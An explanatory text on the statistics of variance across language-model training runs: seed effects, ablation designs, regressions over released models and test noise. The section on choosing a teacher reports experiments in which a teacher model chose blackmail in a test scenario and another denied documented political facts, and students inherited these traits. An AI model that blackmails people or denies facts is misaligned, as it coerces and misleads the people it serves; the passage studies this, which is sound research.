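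| Size | Squared bias | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Fine-tuning part of the seed variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 68% |
| Small | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 68% |
| Medium | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 74% |
| Base | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 81% |
| Large | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 86% |

The fine-tuning seed mattered more than the pretraining seed at every model size, and the difference grew with size. Across the three tasks, the fine-tuning seed produced two to eight times as much variance. Models that are nearly always right have little room for variance, so Zhong and colleagues also compared questions on which the models had the same bias. Larger models still had higher fine-tuning variance. These models are small by current standards, and each was fine-tuned on a single classification task, so the ratios may not hold for a modern assistant.

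The probability that two runs disagree is twice the variance, by the same pairing argument that links ablation effects to total shares. For the largest BERT, the variance was 0.043, and two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model gave different answers 8.6% of the time, exactly twice the variance. But the overall accuracy of such runs had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, because the runs get different questions wrong and the differences cancel over thousands of questions.

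The same cancelling can hide the effect of a training choice. The largest model was about 10 points more accurate than the smallest, but Zhong and colleagues estimate that it did worse on at least 4% of the questions. To account for chance, they mixed large and small models into two equal groups, measured how often the groups differed by as much, and subtracted that rate. Some of the questions on which the largest model did worse had wrong or doubtful labels, but many did not. Choosing a larger model therefore had a positive ablation effect on the average score but a negative one on particular questions.

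These results don't conflict with those on cognitive biases, because OLMo and T5 differ in many ways besides the pretraining seed. The PolyPythias runs, which also vary only the pretraining seed, support the same conclusion as the BERT runs. Training followed a similar course in most of the 50 runs, though a few were outliers.

### Accuracy and the language of reasoning

Later fine-tuning experiments on much larger models have also found large differences between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught several reasoning models to write their reasoning in Greek when the question is in Greek. One was a Qwen model that has about 35 billion weights and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 pieces of reasoning about Greek questions was in Greek, so a Greek speaker might have been unable to follow the reasoning.

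Two researchers spent weeks comparing datasets and training recipes by how accurately the resulting models answered Greek test questions. They then repeated one recipe with three seeds and changed nothing else. The models answered without random sampling, so the differences in their accuracy come from training.

| Seed | Accuracy | Score on logic questions | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning | Median length of the reasoning |
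| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 1.00 | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 1.00 | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 1.00 | 152 words |

The range in accuracy, 7.7 points, was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they gave up five conclusions they had already written down. One concerned a method for picking the best-structured reasoning examples. In a direct test, the examples it picked gave 69.5% accuracy, and a random selection of the same size gave 69.0%.

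The spread looks more like an occasional failure than steady noise. Two seeds agreed almost exactly, while the third did worse on logic questions and often left out the final answer line. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that, in one case, changing the seed lowered the proportion of true statements a model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had begun to answer "unknown" instead. Nothing suggests that it had become worse at logic in general. If such failures happen in about one run in three, a standard deviation describes them poorly, and three runs are too few to estimate it well.

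One effect on accuracy did hold up across 15 separately trained models, a difference of 6.9 points from a second training phase on answers without written reasoning. This is slightly smaller than the range between the three seeds, so a single pair of runs could not have established it. If half the runs in a population included the second phase and the seed had the standard deviation of 4.4 points found here, the phase would account for roughly 38% of the variance and the seed for 62%. A developer who averages over enough runs can rely on the effect, but most of the difference between any two runs would still be due to chance.

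The Greek share was 1.00 with every seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that low variance is partly automatic at the top of a scale, and regard the length of the reasoning as better evidence of stability. In relative terms, however, length varied more than accuracy. The longest median was 15% above the shortest, while the highest accuracy was 11% above the lowest. The result on length is convincing because the median fell from about 1,010 words before fine-tuning to about 150 after it, a drop of 860 words compared with a spread of 20 across seeds. Accuracy rose by only 3 points, which the spread of 7.7 points across seeds could easily obscure.

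### When one stage changes the effect of another

Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models from three companies on the same data, which shows how the effect of fine-tuning depends on the base model. The table gives the median reasoning length in tokens, counted with each model's own tokenizer.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1,788 | 586 |
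| NemotronH (NVIDIA) | 681 | 638 |
| Gpt-OSS (OpenAI) | 396 | 640 |

Fine-tuning cut the reasoning to a third of its length in one model, barely changed it in another and made it 1.6 times as long in the last. An ablation on Qwen alone would have suggested that the recipe saves compute, while one on GPT-OSS alone would have suggested that it wastes compute. Greek needs more than twice as many tokens per word as English in all these models, so a model saves tokens by reasoning in Greek only if it uses fewer than half as many words.

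The last column also qualifies the claim that pretraining dominates. Before this fine-tuning, length differed by a factor of more than four across the three models, and afterwards it differed by less than 10%. The proportion of reasoning in Greek rose from zero to 97–98% in all the released versions. For these two behaviours, the new training data almost erased the differences between the base models, whereas in the experiment on cognitive biases such differences persisted when the dataset changed. This is probably because every Greek reasoning example demonstrated the language and the length, while Tulu-2 and Flan teach nothing in particular about belief bias.

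A later training stage can also correct a problem that an earlier one introduced. The fine-tuned Qwen model left out the requested answer line in 24% of cases. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and the rate fell to 2.5%. The rate stayed flat in a control that received random rewards, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement. Leaving out the answer line was the behaviour that had varied most between seeds. Reasoning in Greek had been stable between seeds, and the model continued to do it 98% of the time after reinforcement learning.

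Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. They used chess because they could control all the data. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights on games played by people, fine-tuned them on synthetic examples of reasoning about moves, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The loss at the end of pretraining was a good predictor of a model's performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, at a rate that rose roughly linearly with the number of pretraining tokens.

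A slope that depends on another choice is an interaction. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a score by 10 points after short pretraining and by 20 points after pretraining twice as long, and that the models score the same without it. If all four combinations are equally common, reinforcement learning accounts for 82% of the variance, pretraining for 9% and the interaction for 9%. If the longer pretraining is instead four times as long and the gain is 40 points, the shares become 58%, 21% and 21%. In both cases, the gain is proportional to the length of pretraining. Reporting that slope is more useful than reporting either set of shares, because readers can use it to work out the effect of ablating reinforcement learning for a model with a different amount of pretraining.

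Shen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made the model play the correct moves it already preferred more often on easy puzzles, while on hard ones it brought out correct moves that the fine-tuned model had almost never played. In a smaller test with mathematical text and a model with 1 billion weights, gains were again higher and faster after longer pretraining. Both tests measured skill on problems with a right answer, and whether refusals or biases follow a similar pattern is an open question.

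### Which behaviours vary with the seed

These experiments suggest that a behaviour is stable across seeds when the training data demonstrates it repeatedly, and unstable when the data does not determine it. Zhong and colleagues attribute the disagreement between their runs to underspecification, which means that many models fit the training data equally well and the seed partly determines which one training produces. For example, a model can fit a dataset of helpful conversations with almost any attitude to the status quo, but it cannot fit examples that are all in Greek if it reasons in English.

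Results on knowledge also fit this account. In the cognitive-bias experiment of Itzhak and colleagues, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored 45%, 46% and 45% on MMLU with the three seeds, although several bias scores of the same models changed sign. MMLU accuracy is an average over thousands of questions, so part of its stability comes from differences on individual questions cancelling out. This doesn't explain all of the contrast, since each bias score is also an average over many test cases. A seed that makes a model favour one kind of answer shifts all the test cases for that bias in the same direction, and averaging can't remove the shift. The drop in accuracy with one of the three Greek seeds looks like the same problem.

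Evidence from repeated seeds on safety-relevant behaviours is limited, but it fits the pattern. Refusal of harmful requests, which developers train directly, varied little between seeds in the experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro. The spread in *Safety for Whom?* was widest for harmless requests, where training only partly determines which ones the model refuses. The larger variation in harmfulness that Fraser and colleagues found came from fine-tuning a model that already had safety training.

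If this explanation is right, unwanted behaviours that no training example addresses should vary more between seeds than trained refusals do. A developer who tests one model and doesn't find such a behaviour would then know little about whether the next run of the same recipe will show it. None of these experiments tested this prediction. A test would require many seeds of one recipe and a score for a behaviour that no training example addresses.

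## Can released models stand in for an experiment?

Few outside researchers can afford to train one large model, let alone dozens, but they can test models that others have trained. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports that the repository Hugging Face had passed three million models by 2026. Researchers who treat released models as a population of training runs pay only for the testing, but they can't control which training recipes the population contains.

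### Predicting scores from documented features

The usual method is regression. Researchers collect what developers have published about each model, measure a score and fit an equation such as

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*X*₁ + *β*₂*X*₂ + … + *ε*.

The *X*s are recorded features, such as the number of weights or the fraction of code in the training text, and *ε* is the part of the score they don't predict. The coefficient *β*₁ is the expected difference in score between two models that differ by one unit in the first feature and match on the others. It equals an average ablation effect only if nothing in *ε* is related to the features.

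In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) studied 92 base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion weights. Many developers had not published the make-up of their data, so the researchers also had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and sorted these by type. They fitted decision trees instead of a linear equation and tested the predictions on models left out of the fitting. The table gives the average error in percentage points on three benchmarks.

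| Benchmark | Always predicting the median | Using size and training tokens | Adding other features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The extra features reduced the error by 3 to 28% across all the benchmarks. Models trained on more code did better at programming but worse at reasoning in everyday language, and 15 to 25% code was a reasonable balance. Models that generated more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA.

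In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used fewer features and more models. They regressed 809 models' scores on training compute, release period and developer. The scores came from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Using Shapley values, they credited 32% of the variation to compute. Release period and developer together accounted for about 21%, and the remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rose to 45%.

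They also used the equation to compare the best model of the first period, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared technical progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3. Compute therefore accounts for more than the whole gain between these two models, although it explains a third of the differences across the population. Its contribution of 2.9 resembles an ablation effect, but nobody trained GPT-4.5 with Llama 2's compute to check it, and the compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates.

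### Choices made together and choices left out

A regression can separate the effects of two choices only if some developers made one without the other. Suppose that 49 of 100 released models have both a data filter and preference dataset A, 49 have neither, one has only the filter and one has only the dataset. As in the imaginary population, the filter adds 20 points to the refusal rate, the dataset adds 8, and the seed has a standard deviation of 3. The 98 models with both or neither show fairly precisely that the two choices together add 28 points, but how the regression splits the 28 depends entirely on the other two models. Each estimated effect has a standard error of 2.1 points, about the same as in a balanced experiment with eight runs. If the developer that used only the filter also did something else unusual, the regression will attribute the result to the filter.

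A feature's estimated effect can also change when researchers add other features to the regression. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely 77 open models matched people's judgements of which objects are similar. Pretraining on images as well as text showed no effect when analysed alone, but a negative effect once the regression included other features. Neither result has a clear causal meaning unless we know why developers combined those features.

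Unrecorded choices cause a worse problem, because the regression attributes their effects to the recorded ones. Suppose the amount of code in pretraining has no effect on refusals, but 80% of the models with a lot of code also had extra refusal examples in post-training, compared with 30% of the models with little code. If those examples raise the refusal rate by 20 points and no developer documents them, the models with more code will refuse 10 points more often. The regression will attribute all 10 points to code, and a larger sample will make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their features may miss relevant details of training, particularly of optimization.

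Test conditions can mislead in the same way. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026; not the statisticians Gao and Zhao) studied 27,803 published records of 80 models working as agents. Each model ran inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. If one talkative model had produced most of a harness's records, a regression on task and harness alone would treat the talkativeness as an effect of the harness. The researchers therefore gave each model its own term in the regression and dropped harnesses used with only one model.

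After these adjustments, newer models planned more and used less energetic language. But release date is only a proxy for everything developers changed between releases.

### Runs that nobody releases

Developers rarely release a model that turned out badly. Suppose half of all runs use a risky training method. Runs without it score 70 on some test. Half the runs with it also score 70, but the other half fail and score 30. Across all runs, the method lowers the average score by 20 points and accounts for a third of the variance, or two thirds including its interaction with the seed. If developers discard the failures, every released model scores 70 and the method appears harmless, even though half the runs that use it fail.

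Milder selection makes effects look smaller without hiding them entirely. Suppose two independent choices each add 10 points to a base score of 60, each is made in half the runs, and developers release only models that score at least 70. Released models with the first choice average 75 and those without it average 70, so its effect seems to be 5 points. Including both choices in the regression would recover the full 10 points, but this is impossible if nobody recorded the second choice.

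Liu and colleagues checked for one form of selective reporting, in which noisy results attract attention because they look large. After a standard correction, the average effects of architectural choices were small. The researchers say they cannot comment on designs that nobody trained or reported, and no correction based only on released models can recover those designs.

### Models with common ancestors

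Gilestro points out that most models on Hugging Face are fine-tunes, distillations or merges of a few base models. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, 211 base models underlie 770 leaderboard entries, and fine-tuned models take their token counts from their base models.

Related models provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose a researcher has 200 models, 20 from each of ten base models, and the base model accounts for 70% of the variance in their scores. The 200 models then provide about as much information about the effect of a pretraining choice as 14 independent ones would. A regression that treats them as independent will give a standard error nearly four times too small. Mertens and colleagues adjust their standard errors for similarity between models from the same developer, but this adjustment doesn't cover models that different developers built on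 the same base.

Repeated tests of the same model create a similar problem. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) compared 18 models from six developers on measures such as sycophancy and false balance (treating two positions as equal when the evidence favours one). There were several hundred answers per developer on each measure, but they came from only three or four models, and Bosnjakovic warns that the significance tests therefore overstate the strength of the evidence. Meta's models had the most false balance of the five developers ranked, largely because one model with 8 billion weights scored 2.23 on a five-point scale, while two other Meta models scored 1.44 and 1.34. Leaving out the small model moved Meta from fifth place to third.

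Researchers can reduce the problem by testing fewer related models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) measures agreement between models using only one model from each of ten series, and finds similar results with one from each of eight developers. Linguists and biologists used to choose balanced samples of languages and species for the same reason, but *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) explains that such sampling wastes most of the data and still doesn't make the cases fully independent.

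In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing relatives instead. Two sister species share the same history until they split, so the difference between them reflects only what happened afterwards. Similarly, the difference between two fine-tunes of one base model reflects only their later training and chance. This works well for studying post-training, but studying pretraining choices requires comparing base models, and there are far fewer of those. The method also needs a family tree, and merging or distillation can link separate branches.

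### Missing heritability

Geneticists have found that the similarity of relatives suggests a much larger genetic influence than measured genes can explain. According to the essay *Missing Heritability*, twin studies put the heritability of educational attainment (how far people get in school) at about 40%. Scores calculated from people's DNA predict only 14 to 17% of the variance.

Much of this smaller figure is still indirect. Some genes predict education only because they are more common in groups with a different culture or social position. People also tend to choose partners like themselves, which causes genes for separate traits to occur together. And parents' genes can affect how they raise their children, who inherit many of the same genes. Comparing siblings removes most of this confounding, because siblings have the same parents and differ by chance in which genes they inherit. In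 such comparisons, the genetic contribution falls from 14% to about 4%.

Researchers disagree about the missing part. Some think it lies in rare variants that ordinary genetic tests don't detect. Others, including the geneticist Sasha Gusev, think twin studies give estimates two or three times too high, or measure something other than direct genetic effects. Larger samples have not settled the question. Increasing the sample from one million to three million people improved the prediction only from 12% to 14%.

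Released models can show a similar gap. Bosnjakovic found that the standard deviation between developers' averages was 0.84 to 2.09 times that between models from one developer, depending on the measure. With three models per developer, the random-effects formula puts the developer's share of the variance at roughly 27% and 80% for these two ratios. But these shares don't show which training choices matter, and the features a developer publishes may explain little of the similarity between its models. The rest could come from unpublished choices or from interactions between choices. If the models descend from one pretraining run, they also share the effects of that run's seed, which even a complete description of the recipe would not explain.

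### Choosing the teacher

Training on data written by another model can also make models alike. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's answers. Gilestro cites documented post-training pipelines in which models generated more than 98% of the data. Researchers can test this effect by experiment, because they can choose the teacher and keep the prompts the same.

In one experiment, the teacher was a Gemma 3 model that tends to express distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. Researchers collected its answers to 20,000 general prompts and removed about 1,000 that a judge model flagged for any negative emotion. They then fine-tuned a student, a Qwen base model from a different family, on the rest. The student still expressed more distress than a control student trained on answers from a Llama model. Removing about twice as many answers made little difference.

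A second experiment used a Qwen teacher that often denied documented facts about politically sensitive events in China. Only four of the 20,000 training examples touched on such subjects, and the researchers removed them. After training on the rest, the student, a small Llama model, denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1%. A regression on the topics in the training data would have missed the cause, because the data contained almost nothing about China. When the researchers added 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model, the student's denial rate fell to about 5%.

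Inheritance also depended on the student model. A Gemma 4 teacher chose blackmail almost every time in a test scenario. Training on its answers raised a Nemotron model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%, averaged over three seeds, but a Qwen base model trained the same way hardly ever chose blackmail. Deleting the role-play prompts from Nemotron's training data, about 4% of the total, made no difference. Keeping those prompts but replacing the answers with another model's reduced the rate to 9%. Both changes ablate the same data, but the first compares it with no data and the second with another model's answers. The researchers used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, with a high learning rate, so the effects could be larger or smaller in commercial distillation.

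### From regression to ablation

Despite these problems, regressions across released models can help researchers decide which ablations to run. Liu and colleagues tested two of their findings by training models with 460 million weights on different mixtures of data. The results mostly agreed with the regression. Moderate amounts of code gave the best balance between programming and ordinary language, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell as the fraction of web text rose. Contrary to the prediction, a second measure on TruthfulQA was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. The regression could not show that code or web text caused the differences between released models, but it helped Liu and colleagues choose those two from a long list of features that would have taken a lot of compute to test one by one.

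Released models also cover scales that outside researchers can't reach. The best model in the last period studied by Mertens and colleagues used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best model in the first period. An ablation on a small model may not predict what happens at that scale, as the experiments with filtered web text showed. If small controlled runs and a regression across large models agree, together they are considerably stronger evidence than either alone, because the runs rule out confounding and the regression shows that the pattern continues at larger sizes.

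Released models are the population of interest for someone who wants to know why the models people use differ. An experiment can measure the effect of a filter much more reliably, but it can't show how many developers use one.

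## How many training runs does each measure need?

An ablation effect is the difference between two averages, and chance affects both. If the seed gives the score a standard deviation of *σ*, and a researcher trains *n* runs with the choice and *n* without it, the standard error of the effect is

SE = *σ*√(2/*n*).

For a seed standard deviation of 3 points, as in the imaginary population, this gives:

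| Runs per arm | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 1.0 |

A single pair of runs is enough to detect the filter's 20-point effect, which is almost five standard errors. The preference dataset's 8 points are less than two standard errors. To have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ at the 5% significance level, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that a researcher needs about

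*n* = 2((1.96 + 1.28)*σ*/Δ)²

runs per arm. That is three for an effect of 8 points and 48 for an effect of 2 points. In their own Greek experiment, with a standard deviation of 4.4, an effect of 6.3 points would have needed about 11 runs per arm and one of 3.2 points about 40. They could afford neither.

These figures assume that *σ* is known. With three runs per arm and *σ* estimated from those runs, a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of the usual two.

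### Estimating a spread

A variance decomposition needs more runs because a few runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary. The standard deviation of 4.4 points came from three seeds, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Using the ends of that interval in the formula above, detecting a 6.3-point difference would take anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per arm. With ten seeds, the interval would run from 0.69 to 1.8 times the estimate, and with fifty, from 0.84 to 1.25 times.

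These intervals also assume that scores follow a normal distribution, and that assumption fits badly if training occasionally fails. In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among 50 runs, both with sudden spikes in the loss. Both were among the ten runs of the largest model, which has 410 million weights. A random sample of three of those ten runs would miss both outliers 47% of the time.

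Running more seeds doesn't help estimate the standard deviation across all the preference datasets a developer could have used. In the earlier example, five datasets gave a 95% interval of 3 to 14 points. With two datasets, the interval would be 2.5 to 180 points, wider than the whole scale, even if we knew that the two differed by exactly 8 points.

Extra runs are better used on more datasets than on more seeds per dataset. If the choice of dataset accounts for half the variance, ten datasets with two seeds each give an estimate of that share with a standard error of about 25 percentage points. Reducing the error to 10 points takes about 57 datasets, or 114 runs.

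Estimating a choice's share of the variance takes far fewer runs if only two of its values are of interest, because the researcher can calculate the share from the effect of switching between them. The calculation squares the effect, which roughly doubles the relative error. If the effect is 8 points with a standard error of 1, its relative error is about 13%, and the relative error of the variance it contributes is about 25%.

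### Thirty-two runs and five choices

Suppose a developer has 32 runs to study five choices, including the filter and the dataset, with two options each. In a full factorial design, the developer trains each of the 32 combinations once. Comparing the 16 runs with the filter to the 16 without it gives an estimate of the filter's effect, and regrouping the same 32 runs by dataset gives an estimate of the dataset's effect. In a one-at-a-time design, the developer divides the runs among a baseline recipe and five variants that each change one choice, so each comparison with the baseline uses only about a third of the runs.

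| Design | Standard error of each effect | With *σ* = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full factorial | 0.35*σ* | 1.1 points |
| One at a time, six equal arms | 0.61*σ* | 1.8 points |
| One at a time, 12 baseline runs and 4 of each variant | 0.58*σ* | 1.7 points |

If every arm had the same number of runs, the one-at-a-time design would need 96 runs to match the precision of the factorial design. The datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues use the same principle as the factorial design, but with 50,000 choices, each being whether to include a particular training image. Every run contributes to the estimate for every image.

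The two designs estimate different things if choices interact. The factorial gives the effect of the filter averaged over all settings of the other choices, while the one-at-a-time design gives its effect in the baseline recipe. In the modified example, where dataset A makes up for a missing filter, the filter's effect is 20 points without dataset A and zero with it, so the average is 10 points. A developer can also use the factorial to estimate the filter's effect in a single recipe, by adding the filter's interactions with each of the other four choices to its average effect. The standard error is then 0.79*σ*, which is larger than in the one-at-a-time design. Changing one choice at a time is therefore more efficient for someone who cares about a single recipe and expects interactions. A factorial is better for estimating variance shares, which depend on the interactions as well as the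 average effects.

A *fractional factorial* uses only some of the combinations, so it can't separate certain effects from certain interactions. Suppose a developer tests the filter, the dataset and the learning rate in four runs instead of eight, and the learning rate has no effect. The scores come from the modified example, without seed noise.

| Filter | Dataset | Learning rate | Refusal rate |
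| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | B | High | *b* |
| Yes | B | Low | *b* + 20 |
| No | A | Low | *b* + 28 |
| Yes | A | High | *b* + 28 |

The runs with a high learning rate average *b* + 14 and those with a low learning rate average *b* + 24, so a high learning rate seems to lower refusals by 10 points. This difference actually comes from the interaction between the filter and the dataset.

Testing a larger fraction of the combinations loses less information. With five choices, a developer can pick 16 of the 32 combinations so that each average effect is confounded only with the interaction among the other four choices, which is probably small. Training each of the 16 with two seeds takes 32 runs and gives the same standard error as the full factorial. It also gives a direct estimate of the seed variance, which the full factorial can't provide because it trains each recipe only once.

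Both calculations assume 32 separate training runs. A developer who wants to save compute might pretrain only four base models, two with the filter and two without, and fine-tune each in eight ways. If pretraining seeds contribute a standard deviation of 2 points and later stages bring the total to 3, the standard error of the filter's effect doubles to about 2.2 points. The estimates for the fine-tuning choices are no less precise, since the developer can compare them within each base model.

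### Noise from the test

Some of the spread between runs comes from the sampling of test prompts. If a model refuses 30% of 200 prompts, the standard error of that rate is √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or 3.2 points, slightly more than the 3-point standard deviation due to the seed. If each run answered its own random set of 200 prompts, scores would have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and sampling noise would account for more than half the variance. With 2,000 prompts per run, it would account for about a tenth.

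Usually every run answers the same prompts. A set that happens to be easy then raises all the scores and cancels out of comparisons between runs. For the rest, Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, uses a formula from the theory of educational testing. With *n* runs, *m* prompts and *r* answers to each prompt, the variance of an average score is

*V*₁/*n* + *V*₂/(*nm*) + *V*₃/(*nmr*).

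*V*₁ is the variance from real differences between runs, *V*₂ is the variance from differences in which prompts each run finds hard, and *V*₃ is the variance from randomness in the answers. Adding prompts or repeating the test takes much less compute than training, but it can reduce only *V*₂ and *V*₃, not *V*₁.

Reveron-Fonseca used maps in a small computer game as his "prompts". He trained a network with a memory and one without on 30 seeds each, then tested every saved model three more times. About ten seeds per network were enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. He also examined a common pass-or-fail verdict, which counts a network as having "acquired" the task if its success rate passes a threshold at two consecutive checks. Test noise produced 76% of the variance in this verdict, and detecting the same gap would have taken about a hundred seeds. A developer who reduces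 a refusal rate to "safe" or "unsafe" may lose information in the same way.

Even a precisely measured ablation effect can come from removing something other than what the researcher meant to remove, so more seeds would not have revealed what the network's memory was for. The network with memory scored 25 points higher than the one without, but memory also lets a network count its steps, which helps because each game ended after a fixed time and the reward shrank as time passed. When a network of the same size without memory received the time as an input, it came within 3.3 points on new maps.

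### How much of the spread is real?

Even when a model always gives the same answers, a test's limited number of questions adds noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (first released as *Calibrated Chaos*), measured this noise by training the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

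To find out whether the lucky runs were better models, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Mistakes on different images were almost independent. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.149 points, compared with the 0.145 expected if mistakes were fully independent. From the small excess in variance, Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited new images of the same kind would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points between runs. By that estimate, about 95% of the variance on the test set was noise.

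Such noise can hide a change in the real variance between models. Doubling the learning rate raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimates that the real variance rose fivefold.

This result had two exceptions, both relevant to language models. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large 1,000 times on a small dataset, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on unlimited data, so nearly all the variation came from real differences between runs. Real variation was also larger when test data differed from training data. For classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Many safety tests use prompts unlike most of the training data, so differences between seeds on these tests may not be mostly noise.

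Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that small, unreliable benchmarks explain much of the variation in gender-bias scores between their runs. That may be true of those benchmarks, but it can't explain the status-quo scores that Itzhak and colleagues report, which ranged from −0.53 to 0.27 across three seeds. Even if their 1,000 test cases provided only as much information as 200 independent ones, the standard error would be at most 0.07.

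Scores also vary between training runs of larger language models. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens eight times, each with a different seed. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on BoolQ and 1 to 3 on other multiple-choice and prediction tests. On FDA and SWDE, which test retrieval from a text, they varied by 9 and 8 points. The variation was still large when all runs used the same data order and differed only in their initial weights.

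Allen-Zhu concludes that only differences larger than these ranges are meaningful. That threshold is about right for comparing single runs, because the range of eight normally distributed scores averages 2.8 standard deviations, roughly how much two single runs must differ for the difference to be statistically significant. But it is too strict for comparing averages. With eight runs per arm, a difference about a third as large would be significant.

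### Same seed, different data

A researcher can give the runs in both arms the same seeds and analyse the differences within pairs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that this helps if a seed that gives a high score in one arm also tends to give one in the other. If *ρ* is the correlation between the paired scores and both arms have the same spread, the standard error becomes

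SE = *σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

When the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, pairing gives the same precision as ten times as many unpaired runs. Sharma tested pairing in a simulated economy where a government learns its tax policy, with or without a basic income. Across 22 seeds, the correlations were between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, the 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it.

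With three pairs of runs, pairing narrows the 95% interval only if the correlation is above about 0.6. Three pairs give a less reliable estimate of the standard error than six independent runs do, so the interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side instead of 2.8. Sharma says that pairing does no harm if the correlation is zero, which is true of the standard error but not of the interval.

Such a high correlation seems unlikely between two pretraining runs on different data. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a partly trained network, changed as little as one weight in one copy, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. When they made the change early in training, the copies reliably ended up as different networks. Training on a different dataset changes far more than one weight, starting with the first step.

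Networks with different weights could still have similar scores, so this doesn't prove that the correlation is zero. Jordan provides more direct evidence. That work confirms an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the initial weights can make two networks disagree on as many predictions as changing the seed would, although the result depended on how long the networks were trained. For pretraining, it is therefore sensible to treat runs with the same seed but different data as independent unless their scores turn out to be correlated.

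In fine-tuning, by contrast, two runs can start from the same base model. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than newly initialised ones, although stability varied between tasks and more pretraining sometimes reduced it. Pairing runs by base model removes the variation that comes from pretraining, even if fine-tuning seeds have unrelated effects in the two arms.

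This instability also affects total shares, because their formula uses pairs of runs with the same seed. If changing the dataset also changes the seed's effect unpredictably, the difference within a pair includes two independent draws of seed noise. In the original imaginary population, the preference dataset's total share would then be 62% instead of 49%. The extra 13 points are technically an interaction between the dataset and the seed, but they don't reflect what the dataset teaches the model. Averaging over seeds before calculating the shares removes most of this effect.

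### From small models to large ones

If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of weights, the compute for a run grows with the square of the number of weights. A full factorial of 32 runs with 125 million weights each takes half as much compute as one run with a billion. But this saving is useful only if the smaller models' results also hold for the larger model.

Small training runs can rank datasets in much the same order as larger ones if they use suitable settings. Wang and colleagues ranked 23 pretraining datasets by the loss of a model with 125 million weights, then compared this with the ranking from billion-weight models tuned separately for each dataset. The rankings often disagreed when the small model used an ordinary learning rate, but their rank correlation was above 0.95 when it used a very low one. Wang and colleagues explain that when each update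 is tiny, the change in loss depends almost entirely on whether the training text moves the weights in a direction that also lowers loss on the test text. Larger updates add effects from the curvature of the loss, which can reverse the order of two datasets. Their proof that the low rate preserves rankings covers only a simplified kind of network, and their experiments measure loss, which may not behave like a refusal rate.

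Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) also found, in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, that changes in training data generally affect the predictions of small and large language models in similar but not identical ways. Even the direction of an effect can change with model size, as it did with the filtered web text that helped small models but eventually held back larger ones.

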